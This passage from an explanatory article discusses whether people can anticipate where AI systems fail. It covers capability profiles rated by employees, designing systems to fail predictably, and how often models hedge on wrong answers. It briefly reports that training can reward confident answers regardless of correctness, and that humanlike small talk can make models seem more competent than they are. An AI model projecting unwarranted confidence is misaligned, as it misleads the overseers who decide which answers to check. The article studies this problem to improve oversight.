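To apply the profiles to work, the researchers asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their jobs. The resulting scores differ more between systems than between tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in all 18 work activities, and its scores ranged only from 4.1 to 4.6, while the four weakest systems scored between 1.7 and 3.4. The scores could help a firm choose a system, but they would be little help to a manager deciding which tasks to give a system already in use.

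The scores also don't predict how often a system will succeed. Employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the work required, and Prunty and colleagues present the scores only as a way to find promising tasks for a pilot. They tested the method on 20 simulated systems, and it recovered the systems' strengths and weaknesses accurately (a correlation of 0.92). But they generated the simulated answers with the same formula they used to analyze them, so this doesn't show that real systems follow the formula.

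A profile can also reintroduce the assumption that an AI system works as a person does. The employees described what their work demands of a person, and Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system may do the same work differently. In their example, people rely on planning when they code, but a system may rely more on recognizing patterns.

No published trial appears to have tested whether people who see a capability profile predict an AI system's successes better than people who don't. The earlier trials give some reason to doubt that they would, since people struggled to apply even a single sentence about a system's weakness.

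### Making systems fail where people expect

Developers could instead change the system so that its failures are easier to anticipate. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with systematic failures can be much easier to use than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably.

A less accurate system can be at least as good as a more accurate one if its manager can recognize the kind of task it gets wrong. Suppose one system gets 95 of 100 tasks right, and its errors could be anywhere. Another gets only 90 right, but all ten errors are among 15 tasks of a kind the manager can recognize. With the second system, the manager can catch every error by checking those 15 tasks. With the first, the manager must either check all 100 or let five errors through. The second system is therefore at least as good if missing an error is at least three times as bad as having to check a task.

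The errors in this example need to be recognizable, but they don't have to be humanlike, because players of the assembly-line game learned an arbitrary pattern. Humanlike errors would mainly let users learn the pattern faster.

Making a system more predictable can make it more or less capable, depending on how developers do it. Removing failures on tasks that people find easy would make it both more predictable and more capable. Developers already try to do this, but Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which practitioners said that fixing one problem often caused failures elsewhere. Making a system fail, or refuse, where people expect it to fail would make it less capable. For example, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that failed on the tasks humans find hard would lose most of its successes on the Dutch word puzzles that all three human solvers failed.

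Nobody appears to have measured this trade-off in a current language model. The closest evidence comes from Bansal and colleagues, who tested a penalty for new errors in small prediction programs and found that it reduced accuracy only slightly at first. But the penalty kept the programs consistent with their earlier versions, not with what people expect.

An easier change is to make a system's answers better reflect its reliability. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests training models to express uncertainty accurately and paying attention to humanlike language, such as empathy and small talk, which can make models seem more competent than they are. The experiment that presented an AI as a "black box" somewhat supports the second idea. Training can make the first harder to achieve because raters often prefer confident answers, whether or not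 those answers are correct.

Current models differ widely in how often they express doubt. In the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues examined, Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unknown whether hedging could help an overseer decide which answers to check.
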